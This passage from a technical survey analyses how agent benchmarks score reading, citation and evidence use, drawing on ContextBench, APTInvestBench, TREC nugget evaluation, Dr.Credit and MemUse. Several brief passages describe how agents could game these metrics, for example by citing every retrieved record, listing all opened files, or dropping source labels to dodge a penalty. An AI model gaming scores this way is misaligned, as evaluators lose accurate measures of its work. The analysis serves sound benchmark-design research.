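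The designer can also change what counts as enough evidence. In the intrusion logs, one record may show that a process created a file but identify the process only by a number. Another record links that number to a program. Of the actions the full logs can establish, 70.1% need at least two records. Wang and colleagues scored the same reports under three rules. The standard rule requires a set of records that together establish the action. A lenient rule accepts any one related record, and a strict rule requires every related record in the logs, including redundant ones.

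GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% under the standard rule and 50.7% under the lenient one. The difference comes from about nine actions in every hundred for which it cited something relevant that did not establish what happened. Four older MiniMax models scored at most 14.7% even under the lenient rule, so the need for complete evidence does not explain their low scores. The strict rule rewards volume most, because an agent that already has sufficient evidence must still collect the duplicates.

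These figures concern citations. To test a point for reading in the same way, a designer would score the same runs under two rules, one that gives credit if any required line reached the model and one that gives credit only if all of them did. A large gap between the scores would show that the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is right. Rescoring also can't show how agents would behave if their developers trained them on the new rule.

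### Would reading credit change a ranking?

APTInvestBench awards no points for reading, but its published results are detailed enough to calculate the effect of adding them. The results give the share of actions for which each agent's queries returned sufficient evidence, and the share for which its report cited sufficient evidence. The last column below combines the two shares using the weights from the worked example, with citation standing in for use. The table covers the models ranked third to seventh out of eleven.

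| Model | Evidence cited | Evidence returned | 80% cited + 20% returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 57.9 | 44.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.2 | 46.8 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.7 | 49.6 | 32.1 |

Giving reading credit a weight of 0.1 would be enough to move GPT-5.6 Terra from sixth place to fourth. The original order was already uncertain, since the 95% interval for MiniMax-M3's lead over Terra runs from −11.3 to 9.6 points. Reading credit would break this near-tie in favour of Terra, which found more evidence and cited a smaller share of it.

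The order reverses more sharply in the benchmark's comparison of harnesses, for which Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four of them. Ref-ReAct came last on evidence returned (36.5%) but first on evidence cited (32.3%), while Codex came first on evidence returned (42.8%) and tied for second on evidence cited (29.6%). In a score combining the two measures, Codex would overtake Ref-ReAct only if evidence returned had a weight above about 0.3. The 95% intervals for all the differences in citation between harnesses include zero, so neither order is secure. Ref-ReAct's lead in citation may also come partly from citing more records, because its reports cited 15.0 per established action, compared with 7.1 to 8.2 for the other harnesses.

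### Thresholds and units

Whether an agent earns a point for reading also depends on how much of a file must reach the model and whether the grader counts files or lines. *Agent Retrieval Bench* varied both. One of its measures fills a budget of 8,000 tokens with the files that a search system ranks highest, and gives credit for a required file if at least one token of it fits. Raising this threshold in steps to 128 tokens did not change the order of twelve systems or lower any score by more than 0.0081.

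The method almost guaranteed this result. It packs whole files into the budget and cuts off only the last one, so the threshold can affect at most one file per question. A benchmark whose agents often see short search excerpts would be a much harder test.

Scoring systems on lines instead of files did change their order. The marked evidence typically takes up 27 lines, less than 5% of its file, so most of the work remains after a system finds the file. The table shows four of the seven systems scored on lines. The line score is F1, which combines recall and precision and is low if either is low.

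| System | Required files in the top 20 | Required files reached within 8,000 characters | F1 for lines within 8,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.707 (1st) | 0.153 (3rd) | 0.0165 (4th) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.614 (2nd) | 0.252 (1st) | 0.0276 (1st) |
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 0.593 (3rd) | 0.136 (4th) | 0.0234 (2nd) |
| jina-code-embeddings-0.5b | 0.449 (6th) | 0.157 (2nd) | 0.0181 (3rd) |

The middle column shows that Qwen3-8B fell mainly because the budget shrank. It dropped to third with the smaller budget while the unit was still a file, then fell only one more place when the unit changed to lines. A designer should therefore change the budget and the unit separately.

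If an agent's lead disappears when the grader counts lines instead of files, its credit probably came from seeing small parts of many files. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6 Sol would earn full credit for the collection of proofs if the grader counted files, but 57% if it counted lines. Counting lines still rewards volume, because an agent that prints every file in full has perfect recall by either unit.

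### Comparing runs of the same task

Designers can next check whether agents that read more also score higher. Comparing runs of different tasks can give the wrong answer, because agents read more when a task is hard. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, failed runs were longer than successful runs overall, but shorter than successful runs of the same task.

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that wrote research reports on the same 98 financial topics in the same harness. A judge model checked each report for analyses that recur in experts' reports, and the score did not depend on how much the agent had read. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and read an average of 50 pages per report, while Gemini 3.8 Flash came ninth and read an average of five.

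Those two models differ in much more than how many pages they read, so the researchers estimated the link between page reads and scores after allowing for each model's average and each topic's average. They repeated the analysis with a second judge.

| Judge | Also allowing for report length? | Points per log unit of pages read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | 1.2 | 0.55 |
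| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 0.3 | 0.57 |

A log unit is roughly a 2.7-fold increase, so in the first row, doubling the pages read is associated with a gain of about 0.8 points out of 100. That estimate is about twice its standard error, so it is fairly weak evidence of a link. The estimate from the second judge is indistinguishable from zero.

Adjusting for length doesn't show whether the link is an artifact. An agent that reads more may find more worth writing about, and its longer report may deserve a higher score. The adjustment removes that benefit along with any bias the judge has towards long reports.

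The researchers tested for such a bias by altering 30 finished reports. Adding 40% irrelevant text changed the first judge's scores by 1.1 points (95% interval −0.9 to 3.2), and repeating paragraphs changed them by 0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5). When they deleted the passages that answered a question, the average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. The judge's scores therefore depend on content, but the test could not exclude a bias of up to about three points. It also did not include wordy text on the right subject, which might inflate scores more easily.

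A correlation alone cannot show an artifact, because reading can improve the work. If a benchmark does award reading points, the designer can separate the two effects. For the score $(1-w)u + wr$, let $\beta_u$ be the estimated change in use for each extra unit of reading volume, and $\beta_r$ the change in reading credit. With the same runs and the same controls, the change in the whole score is

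$$(1-w)\beta_u + w\beta_r.$$

If $\beta_u$ is close to zero and $\beta_r$ is not, agents that read more gain points without doing better work. This doesn't prove that the extra reading is useless, because an agent may read more on attempts that are going badly, which would hide a real benefit.

Before making this comparison, designers must remove any reading credit that depends on the outcome. Milsom's make-good rule awards the reading point whenever the final file is correct, so reading credit and success would be correlated even if reading had no effect. Similarly, an early version of Mohammadi and colleagues' read-based score included a term that depended on whether the run succeeded, and it separated successful from failed runs with an AUC above 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random run from one group above a random run from the other, so 0.5 is chance level. Without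 that term, the score did no better than chance.

### Changing how much an agent reads

An experiment can avoid the problems of comparing runs that differ by accident, but only if it changes the right variable. An obvious design is to pad a task with irrelevant material. Mohammadi and colleagues did this and found that their score distinguished runs on a lean program from runs on a padded one, while counts of activity did not. They argued that the score therefore measured something better than effort.

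They withdrew the claim after repeating the experiment with twenty runs per condition. This time the activity counts distinguished the two conditions with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.95, while their own score had an AUC of only 0.55 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71). The researchers consider this result as uninformative as the first. Padding tripled the material agents had to work through, which necessarily increased their effort. A difference between the conditions could therefore reflect the extra effort, so the experiment could not show which measure was better.

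A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes what prompts the agent to read. *Agent Retrieval Bench* includes a small experiment like this, in which GPT-5.5 had to select up to three relevant files for each of 45 tasks. In one condition it started with nothing, and in another the researchers first gave it randomly chosen files that the task did not require.

The useless files made the agent explore more. Its average number of tool calls rose from 3.7 to 8.5, and the share of tasks on which it reached at least one required file rose from 51% to 73%. The F1 score of its final selection rose only from 0.322 to 0.344. If a benchmark gave that selection a weight of 0.8 and reaching a required file a weight of 0.2, the useless files would raise the agent's score by about 0.06, and more than 70% of that gain would be credit for reading.

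Starting the agent with files chosen by a good search system, Qwen3-8B, raised contact to 76%, barely more than random files did. A point for reaching a required file would therefore have hardly distinguished helpful starting files from useless ones. The researchers ran each condition only once per task, so the small differences may be due to chance. The rise from 51% to 73% is a difference of ten tasks.

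A sharp rise in reading credit with little change in the work is strong evidence that a score rewards volume. The extra reading may still have helped in some runs. The final selection improved on 27% of the tasks with the random files and got worse on 33%, so a small average change can result from larger effects in opposite directions.

### Differences between harnesses

Agents also read different amounts because their harnesses give them different tools. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models six sets of tools with similar capabilities and ran every combination ten times on 65 software problems. One set added a search tool that accepted questions in ordinary language. A subagent using the same model handled these questions by running standard command-line searches, so the tool gave the agent no access to new information.

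The researchers counted a file as highly relevant if agents had read it in at least three successful runs with each set of tools. The table compares the command line alone with the command line plus the search tool.

| Model | Recall: without / with search tool | Precision: without / with search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.406 / 0.452 | 0.938 / 0.891 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.548 / 0.601 | 0.939 / 0.844 |
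| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.578 / 0.643 | 0.919 / 0.816 |

With the search tool, every model read more of the relevant files and a larger share of irrelevant ones, but solved a broadly similar share of the problems. Credit for recall would therefore have favored models that had the tool. It could also have ranked Kimi K2.5 with the tool above Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it, because Kimi had higher recall in that comparison, although Sonnet was ahead whenever both had the same tools.

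By contrast, when the models could act only by writing Python code, all three took fewer steps and read a smaller share of the relevant files, again with broadly similar success. A designer who saw only the reading credit might conclude that these agents were less attentive.

Counting tokens makes reading volume harder to compare, because an agent sends its conversation to the model again at every step and the total counts the same text many times. Mohammadi and colleagues examined 144 runs that passed every test, using six combinations of model and harness on tasks of three sizes. The average number of tokens sent to the model over a whole run varied 12.8-fold between these groups, but the largest number sent in any one turn varied only 1.8-fold. To compare reading volume fairly, a designer should count each line once and run every model in the same harness.

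## Which scoring rules reward selective reading?

A scoring rule can avoid favouring volume by also counting precision, the share of what the agent read that the task required. Precision alone would give a perfect score to an agent that opens one required file and stops, even if the task required others. Benchmarks that measure precision therefore usually combine it with recall, the share of the required files that the agent read.

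### Precision, recall and the F-measure

The usual combination is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If an agent opens $k$ files, $h$ of which are among the $g$ required ones, F1 simplifies to $2h/(k+g)$. In the worked example with 100 files, the broad reader's F1 is 20/110, or 0.18, because it opened 90 files the task did not require. The selective reader's F1 is 8/16, or 0.50. Replacing recall with F1 in the overall score lowers the broad reader's score from 0.60 to 0.44 and raises the selective reader's from 0.56 to 0.58.

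A designer who cares more about missing evidence than about surplus reading can use the weighted version,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. At $\beta = 1$ this is F1, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches plain recall.

| Reading credit based on | Broad reader's score | Selective reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| F-measure with β = 3 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
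| F-measure with β = 5 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The broad reader outscores the selective one only when $\beta$ exceeds 6, so even a rule that weights recall heavily ranks the two correctly here.

F1 also changes what an agent gains from opening one more file. If the chance that the file is required is $p$, opening it raises the expected score only when

$$\frac{2(h+p)}{k+g+1} > \frac{2h}{k+g}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{h}{k+g}.$$

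Opening another file raises an agent's expected F1 only if the file's chance of being required is more than half the agent's current F1. For the selective reader, that threshold is 25%. A random unopened file has a 6% chance of being required, so the agent needs a good reason to open it.

That threshold doesn't depend on how much harm a missed file would do. In the warehouse folder, an agent that reads only the lease and the March letter has an F1 of 1. If it also checks the other 38 files for a later amendment and finds none, its F1 drops to 0.10, even though the owner would want that check. F1 is a fair measure of broad reading only if the list of required files includes everything a careful agent would open.

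### A length allowance from 2003

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, needed a way to penalize unnecessary material in answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", which have no single correct answer. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), Voorhees rejected using recall alone, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the whole collection.

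Human assessors listed "nuggets" for each question, facts whose presence in a response they could judge yes or no, and marked some as vital. They could count how many of these a response contained, but they found it unworkable to count every fact in a response, which precision requires. Voorhees used length instead. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed nugget it contains. If its length $L$ is within the allowance $A$, its precision is 1. Otherwise its precision is

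$$1 - \frac{L-A}{L} = \frac{A}{L}.$$

Recall counts only vital nuggets. The others earn an allowance but don't raise recall, so a system neither gains nor loses much by including them. The track kept this method, and Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* restates it with one error, defining recall as all matched nuggets divided by the vital ones, which could exceed 1. The 2003 version correctly divides the number of matched vital nuggets by the total number of vital nuggets.

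In the Christopher Reeve example, the response contains two of the three vital nuggets and one other. Its recall is 2/3, and its precision is 1 because it fits within the 300-character allowance. With the $\beta$ of 5 used in the 2003 pilot, it scores 0.68. If the system had spread the same facts over 1,200 characters, its precision would fall to 0.25, but its score would still be 0.63. With the $\beta$ of 3 that TREC used in 2004, the score would fall from 0.69 to 0.57, and with F1 from 0.80 to 0.36. So the choice of $\beta$ determines how much exceeding the length allowance lowers the score. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, a system averaging 165 characters per answer rose from fourth place to first, and one averaging 1,237 fell from sixth to last of eight.

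TREC returned to nuggets when it began testing systems that search a collection and write answers from it, as *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes. Some later scores reward recall with nothing to offset it. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a report by one of the participating teams, found that longer answers to the same question tended to cover more nuggets, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 in the first batch of questions and 0.72 in the second, which TREC marked automatically. The team warns that length is hard to separate from how each system works, but concludes that the automatic marking does not penalise verbosity.

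*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a different safeguard, an F1 score that combines nugget coverage with a precision measure of how well the citations support each sentence. This discourages unsupported padding but would do little against well-sourced but irrelevant sentences.

### What ContextBench found about precision

*ContextBench* applies recall and precision to software repairs. It has 1,136 tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages, and for each task people marked the code an agent needs. An annotator started from the official fix and traced the functions, classes and data it depends on, which took about 40 minutes on average. GPT-5 then tried to write a fix from the marked code alone, and the code counted as sufficient if one of five attempts passed the project's tests. A second annotator removed anything redundant.

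If GPT-5 failed, up to two more annotators started from scratch, and the three then agreed on a final version. Some lists may therefore be based on the annotators' agreement rather than on a working fix.

The marked code averages 460 lines in four files per task. SWE-Explore defined its core as the lines that successful agents had viewed, which came to 1,578 lines in a similar number of files. The tasks differ, but the comparison shows how much precision depends on who chooses the relevant lines. An agent that read 1,578 lines would have a precision of at most 0.29 against a list of 460, even if successful agents had all read the same lines.

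The benchmark compares the agent's code with the marked code by file, by block (a complete definition such as a function or class) and by line. The table shows five agents, all using GPT-5, on a subset of 500 tasks.

| Agent | File recall | File precision | File F1 | Line F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.634 | 0.312 | 0.472 |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.544 | 0.208 | 0.490 |
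| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.130 | 0.490 |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.403 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.452 |

OpenHands has the highest file recall and mini-SWE-agent the highest file F1, but Prometheus, which has the lowest precision of the five, solved the most tasks. It solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent, and some of that lead may be due to luck. Agentless's first place on lines is doubtful because its line F1 is exactly the harmonic mean of its average recall and average precision. The other F1 figures in the table are lower than the harmonic means of their corresponding averages, as one would expect of scores averaged task by task.

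The comparison of models gives even less support to precision as a goal. Of four models in the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest file precision (0.752) and solved the fewest tasks (36.4%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest precision (0.665) and solved the most (53.0%). Ranking the four by file recall gives the same order as ranking them by tasks solved, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

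Reading too narrowly can cause a repair to fail. OpenHands had to fix a time-zone fault that affected several database systems. It searched for a function name that occurs only in the MySQL code and never opened the corresponding SQLite and Oracle files, although they appeared in a folder listing. It repaired only MySQL, even though it had reproduced the fault in SQLite.

*ContextBench* advises against treating its precision as a strict penalty for reading additional code that might help. Precision is more useful for comparing agents that succeed about equally often. If two agents solve the same tasks and one selects far less unneeded code, a person can check that agent's choices more easily.

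### Judging what the agent selects

The recall and precision figures in *ContextBench* penalize broad reading less than they appear to. Before submitting a fix, the agent has to list the files and line ranges it used, and the benchmark compares this list with the marked code. An agent can therefore open many files, pick out the right ones at the end and still have perfect precision.

Scoring an agent's final selection of files tests whether it can distinguish the files a task requires from those it doesn't, which an agent may fail to do even after seeing all the required files. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, the F1 of GPT-5.5's final selection rose from 0.32 to 0.63 when it was given the required files at the start, but it still selected files that the task did not require.

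Three further measures in *ContextBench* describe how an agent reached its selection. *Efficiency* is the agent's recall so far, averaged over all its reading steps, so it is high if the agent finds the required code early. *Redundancy* is the average share of each new reading that the agent had already seen. *Usage drop* is the share of the required code the agent saw but left out of its final list:

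$$\text{usage drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{required code in the final list}}{\text{required code the agent saw}}.$$

| Model | Efficiency | Redundancy | Usage drop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.591 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.472 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.658 | 0.708 | 0.196 | 0.530 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.431 | 0.364 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.616 | 0.672 | 0.435 | 0.402 |

Despite its name, efficiency rewards volume in two ways. An agent that printed the whole project in its first step would score a perfect 1. An agent can also raise its average by continuing after it has found everything. If it finds half the required code at step one and the rest at step four, its efficiency is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 0.63, and six useless steps after that would raise it to 0.85. Those extra steps would show up in the redundancy score if the agent reread old files, but not if it opened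 new irrelevant ones. Rereading isn't always a fault, though, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread the most and also solved the most tasks.

Usage drop comes closest to separating what an agent used from what it only saw, and the two models with the largest drop solved the fewest tasks. But it depends on what the agent lists. An agent could reduce its usage drop to zero by listing everything it had opened, though this would lower its precision. An agent may also use a function without listing it. Designers should report usage drop together with precision, and treat usage drop as self-reported.

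### Limits on reading

A designer can also limit how much an agent may do instead of scoring unnecessary reading. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, and compares people with agents that use the same search tool. Given up to ten steps, Gemini 3 Pro and the people both answered about 82% of the test questions correctly. After a single query, however, the people were right about half the time and Gemini about 12% of the time.

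Which agent wins also depends on the step limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Gemini 3 Pro with three steps or fewer, but Gemini 3 Pro wins with ten. Results at a single limit don't show this reversal, so a designer should publish accuracy at several limits. Even then, a "step" can cover very different amounts of reading in different harnesses.

A tight limit can end up testing when agents stop rather than what they choose to read. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) asked agents 65 clinical questions that recent Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical studies) had each answered. In one condition, the benchmark hid the reviews and gave each agent 40 messages to search medical databases and reply. In 43 of 160 runs, the agent never submitted an answer, usually because it kept rewording its searches until it ran out of messages.

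Gumus then doubled the limit for three of the four agents on the 24 questions where any agent had reached the limit. Muse-glimmer's average score rose from 0.275 to 0.569 and ornith-1.5's from 0.113 to 0.400. The fourth agent, nemotron-3.5-super, had scored 0.562 on these questions within the original limit, so its large lead over muse-glimmer disappeared. A software update had changed one of the models' sampling settings between the runs, which may account for a little of the difference. Gumus declined to report the original ranking as a property of the models.

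Designers can also apply a limit to the search system that supplies an agent's first files, but the resulting score only weakly predicts how well the agent selects files. In *Agent Retrieval Bench*, a score for what one such system fitted into 8,000 tokens correlated at only 0.237 with the F1 of agents' final selections across 287 runs. Agents can find missing files later or ignore good ones they already have.

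### Does extra effort pay off?

Instead of limiting effort, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* examines how it relates to success. The researchers arrange an agent's $N$ questions from the fewest tool calls to the most. They then keep a running total, adding $1-\bar{y}$ for each correct answer and subtracting $\bar{y}$ for each wrong one, where $\bar{y}$ is the agent's overall accuracy. With $y_j$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total after $k$ questions and the resulting Kuiper statistic are

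$$D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-\bar{y}), \qquad K = \max_k D_k - \min_k D_k,$$

with $D_0 = 0$. Suppose an agent gets two of four questions right. If they are the two it spent least effort on, the total climbs to 1 and returns to 0, so $K$ is 1. If right and wrong answers alternate, $K$ is 0.5. A high value usually means that the agent spends most of its effort on questions it fails.

People scored 14.6, and agents scored between 22.9 and 73.2, with GPT-5 Mini the highest. On 500 questions at the people's accuracy, chance alone would produce a score of about 11, so their success hardly depended on how long they searched. The scores for people and GPT-5 Mini are not strictly comparable, because the largest possible score, $N\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, varies with accuracy. It is about 73 for people and 111 for GPT-5 Mini. The gap is still wide when the scores are expressed as shares of those maximums,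 at 20% for people and 66% for GPT-5 Mini.

The Kuiper statistic would make a poor score on its own. An agent that gets every question wrong has a perfect 0. GPT-4.1 Nano, with 19.5% accuracy, had a lower value (28.6) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35.1), with 80.6%. An agent that tries longer on hard questions and fails many of them gets a high value, even though its user may want it to keep trying. The researchers read the statistic alongside accuracy, where it can show differences between agents with similar accuracy. GPT-5 was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, but its value was twice as high (52.6 against 25.8).

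### Credit for new evidence only

Scoring rules can also reward selective reading by crediting each piece of evidence only once, as Huang and colleagues' coverage reward does. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to train a small model (8 billion parameters) that researches questions on the web and writes reports. Each question comes with a list of requirements for a good report. For each requirement, a second model keeps a record of the support the agent has already found.

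When the agent opens a page, this judge compares the page with each record. It awards 0 for no new support, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence, up to a total of 1 for the step. A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each requirement supported by an excerpt from a result the agent didn't open.

Adding up these awards would not deter broad reading, because an irrelevant page earns 0 rather than a negative number. During training, Zhu and colleagues deter it by subtracting the average credit per step across eight attempts at the same question, then dividing by the standard deviation. A step that adds nothing therefore counts as worse than average, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. A benchmark that copied only the awards would lose this effect.

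Most of the benefit of the reading credit comes from tracking which evidence the agent has already found. Removing the credit lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 3.5 points out of 100. Keeping the credit but ignoring what the agent had already found lowered it by 3.0. Crediting supporting evidence whether or not it was new therefore raised the average score by only about half a point.

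The trained agent also read less. Its average run fell from 13.2 steps in the first part of training to 7.8 in the last, even though a small part of the reward still rose with the number of searches. With a limit of eight steps, it scored 67.7 on held-out questions. A version trained without reading credit scored 66.4 at best, with a limit of twelve.

Zhu and colleagues also had the judge score saved runs with and without the record. For the agent trained without reading credit, 20.9% of the awards for valuable evidence that the judge made without the record fell to zero when it had the record. The figure was 12.0% for the agent trained with reading credit. A rule that ignores repetition would have given credit in all of these cases. The method may undervalue confirmation, though. A second, independent source that agrees with the first is useful to a careful researcher, but a judge looking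 for new support could award it nothing.

### Penalties that misfire

Deducting points for irrelevant material is the most direct way to discourage it, but Gumus shows how easily this can go wrong. An answer in EvidenceAgentBench can earn 10 to 12 points for its conclusions, sources, account of harms and statement of how certain the evidence is. It loses 4 points if it cites an irrelevant source as support. The score is the remaining points divided by the points available, and a score below 0.6 fails. An answer that cites an irrelevant source therefore passes only if it loses no other points.

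A language model decided when to apply the penalty, and applied it to 29 answers. Twelve of those failed only because of the penalty, including seven from ornith-1.5. Without the penalty, ornith-1.5's average with the reviews available would have been 0.866 instead of 0.839.

In 18 of the 29 cases, the judge wrote in its explanation that the answer had labelled the source as indirect or as context. The rule was supposed to catch sources passed off as support, which these answers had not done. In a coded sample of answers, the judge penalized 5 of the 28 that disclosed an indirect source and none of the 31 that did not. If developers trained agents on this score, the agents could learn to drop the label or the source.

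The judges also disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. On a set of 169 answers, the first judge applied the penalty to 1%, a second to 43% and a third to 5%. They saw only the answer and a list of the records the agent had retrieved, not the content of the cited records. When the reviews were available, the second judge's marks separated three pairs of agents clearly enough to rank them, while the first judge's separated none. Without the penalty, neither judge's marks separated any. Doctors have not yet checked the marking, so nobody knows which judge is closest to expert opinion.

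Replacing the judge with a program removes the disagreement, but penalties can still be too severe. EvidenceAgentBench uses a program to check citations against the transcript and deducts 6 points for citing a source that the agent never retrieved. Ten answers received this penalty and all of them failed, though nine would have passed without it. In eight of the ten, the agent had retrieved the source but mistyped its identifier.

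### Incomplete lists and other routes

All rules that penalize surplus reading count anything missing from the list of required evidence as surplus. This is a weakness because such lists are rarely complete.

*VulContextBench* (2026) covers 111 code changes that introduced a security flaw and lists the surrounding code a reviewer needs to recognise each flaw. In a direct test of these lists, GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the change, and in 75.1% when it also saw the listed code. The lists clearly help overall, but the test doesn't show that each one does. In a quarter of attempts the listed code was not enough for this model, either because the list was missing something or because the model failed to understand the code. An agent that reads further in such a case may be looking for what the list lacks.

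Agents can also solve a task in a different way. *ContextBench* checked 82 tasks for which it had two or three working fixes, tracing the required code separately from each fix. The lists were almost identical, sharing on average 95% of all the code that appeared in either. This suggests that small differences in how a fix is written have little effect on the list. But *ContextBench* chose fixes that were equivalent in meaning, so the check provides little evidence about an agent that solves the problem in another way.

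In the warehouse folder, an agent that opens only an old calendar note and finds the correct date there gets the right answer but scores zero on both recall and precision. Milsom's make-good credit would restore this agent's reading point, but it would not help an agent that took a reasonable route and then failed.

Voorhees's treatment of non-vital nuggets suggests a better way to handle such cases. A designer can sort the files into three groups instead of two: those the task requires, those a sensible agent might open, and those it had no reason to open. Recall then counts only the first group, and precision falls only when the agent opens files from the third. For the notice period, the lease and the March letter are required, any file that might contain a later amendment is acceptable, and the employee's medical letter belongs in the third group. An agent that checks the whole correspondence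 for amendments keeps its full score, while one that opens all forty files loses precision only for those in the third group.

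## How can a score show that the evidence was used?

Precision shows that an agent read little that was irrelevant, but not that it used what it read. An agent that opens only the lease and the March letter has perfect precision even if it ignores the letter. To show that the agent used the evidence, a grader has to connect something it read with something it wrote or did. The methods that take the least work compare texts, and the most convincing ones change the evidence and run the agent again.

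### Word overlap and citations

Word overlap is the share of the evidence's words that also appear in the agent's answer. A program can compute it instantly but should search only the text that the agent wrote. The tool results in a transcript contain the letter, so searching the whole transcript would give full marks to any agent that opened the letter.

Even then, overlap is only a weak sign that the agent used the evidence. An agent may correctly use a letter that extends the notice period to six months, yet its answer, "30 June 2027", may share no words with the letter. Another agent may write "the March letter extends the notice period to six months" and then answer 30 September, so its response overlaps heavily with a letter it didn't use. Overlap is more convincing when the evidence contains something the agent could hardly have found elsewhere, such as a random number that the designer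 planted in one file.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. When a new message depended on something outside the current exchange, a keyword search put a required earlier message among its top five results only 24.8% of the time. A text's wording often doesn't show what the text depends on. The paper also computes evidence coverage for the companion's replies without a judge, and uses it to cross-check two other measures.

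A citation is stronger evidence of use than overlap because the agent connects a claim with a source, and a grader can check whether the source supports the claim. But an agent can reach its conclusion first and look for a supporting file afterwards, or cite everything its searches returned, which the main score in APTInvestBench allows. It can also use a file without citing it, for example by replying only "30 June 2027" after working out the date from the letter.

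### Judges that must point to an action

A grader can instead look for an action that the evidence shaped. Engländer and colleagues did a simple version of this by counting commands that referred to a planted solution. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu and colleagues developed a much more detailed version, MemUse, for the notes that memory systems give to coding agents. It works on saved transcripts, so it needs no new runs. It scores each delivery, meaning one set of notes that arrives in the model's input. A benchmark designer could score each opened file the same way.

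MemUse looks for other sources of the agent's next actions by reconstructing the model's input at each delivery and removing the delivered text.

Each note then gets a *credit window*, the steps of the run whose actions can count as uses of that note. The window opens at the step where the note first reaches the model. It closes if a later delivery of the same note replaces the earlier one, for example when the agent opens the full text of a note it had only previewed. Otherwise it lasts until the end of the run, even if the harness removes the note from the context, because an agent can act on something it read earlier. Long windows were necessary because 51.8% of the notes that agents acted on first influenced an action after the step in which they arrived.

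A language model judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labels each note's influence. A note is *acted on* if the agent takes an action using something specific that only the note had supplied, credits the note for an action, or changes direction to follow the note immediately after it arrives. It is *selected* if the agent uses it only to fetch a fuller version, and *referenced* if the agent mentions it without acting on it. To label a note as acted on, the judge must give at least one *anchor*, the number of a step inside the window at which the agent took the action.

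A program then checks whether the judge has read enough to support its label. The judge must have read in full every step it cites. Before it can label a note as acted on, it must also have read everything else the agent could see when the note arrived. Before it can answer "none", it must have read the whole credit window. Search excerpts don't count as reading. If an answer fails these *coverage checks*, the judge gets a list of the faults and up to two chances to correct it. If the judge still hasn't done the required reading, the label must stay undetermined.

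These checks have the same weakness as any other reading credit. They show that the text reached the judge, not that the judge understood it. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often the judge's labels agree with human judgments.

A label can also stay undetermined after the judge has read everything. In an example from the judge's instructions, an agent receives a note that a function needs a delay between retries, then adds the delay in its next step without mentioning the note. The right label depends on what the agent did before the note arrived.

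| Before the note arrived, the agent had | Influence of the note |
|---|---|
| Written that it planned to add a delay | None |
| Asked whether the retries needed a delay | Undetermined |
| Only displayed the code, which had no delay | Acted on |

In the last case, a capable agent might have added the delay without the note. "Acted on" therefore means that the transcript contains no other source for the delay, which is weaker than showing that the note changed the outcome.

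To combine the labels, Xu and colleagues calculate the share of notes in each delivery that the agent acted on, and average these shares with equal weight. If delivery $d$ contains $n_d$ notes, of which the agent acts on $a_d$, the score over $D$ deliveries is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{a_d}{n_d}.$$

If an agent acts on one of ten notes returned by a search, and then on the only note in a second delivery, its score is the average of the two fractions, (0.1 + 1)/2, or 0.55. Pooling the notes would give 2/11, or 0.18, because ten of the eleven came from the search. A delivery that exactly repeats one the agent can still see adds no weight.

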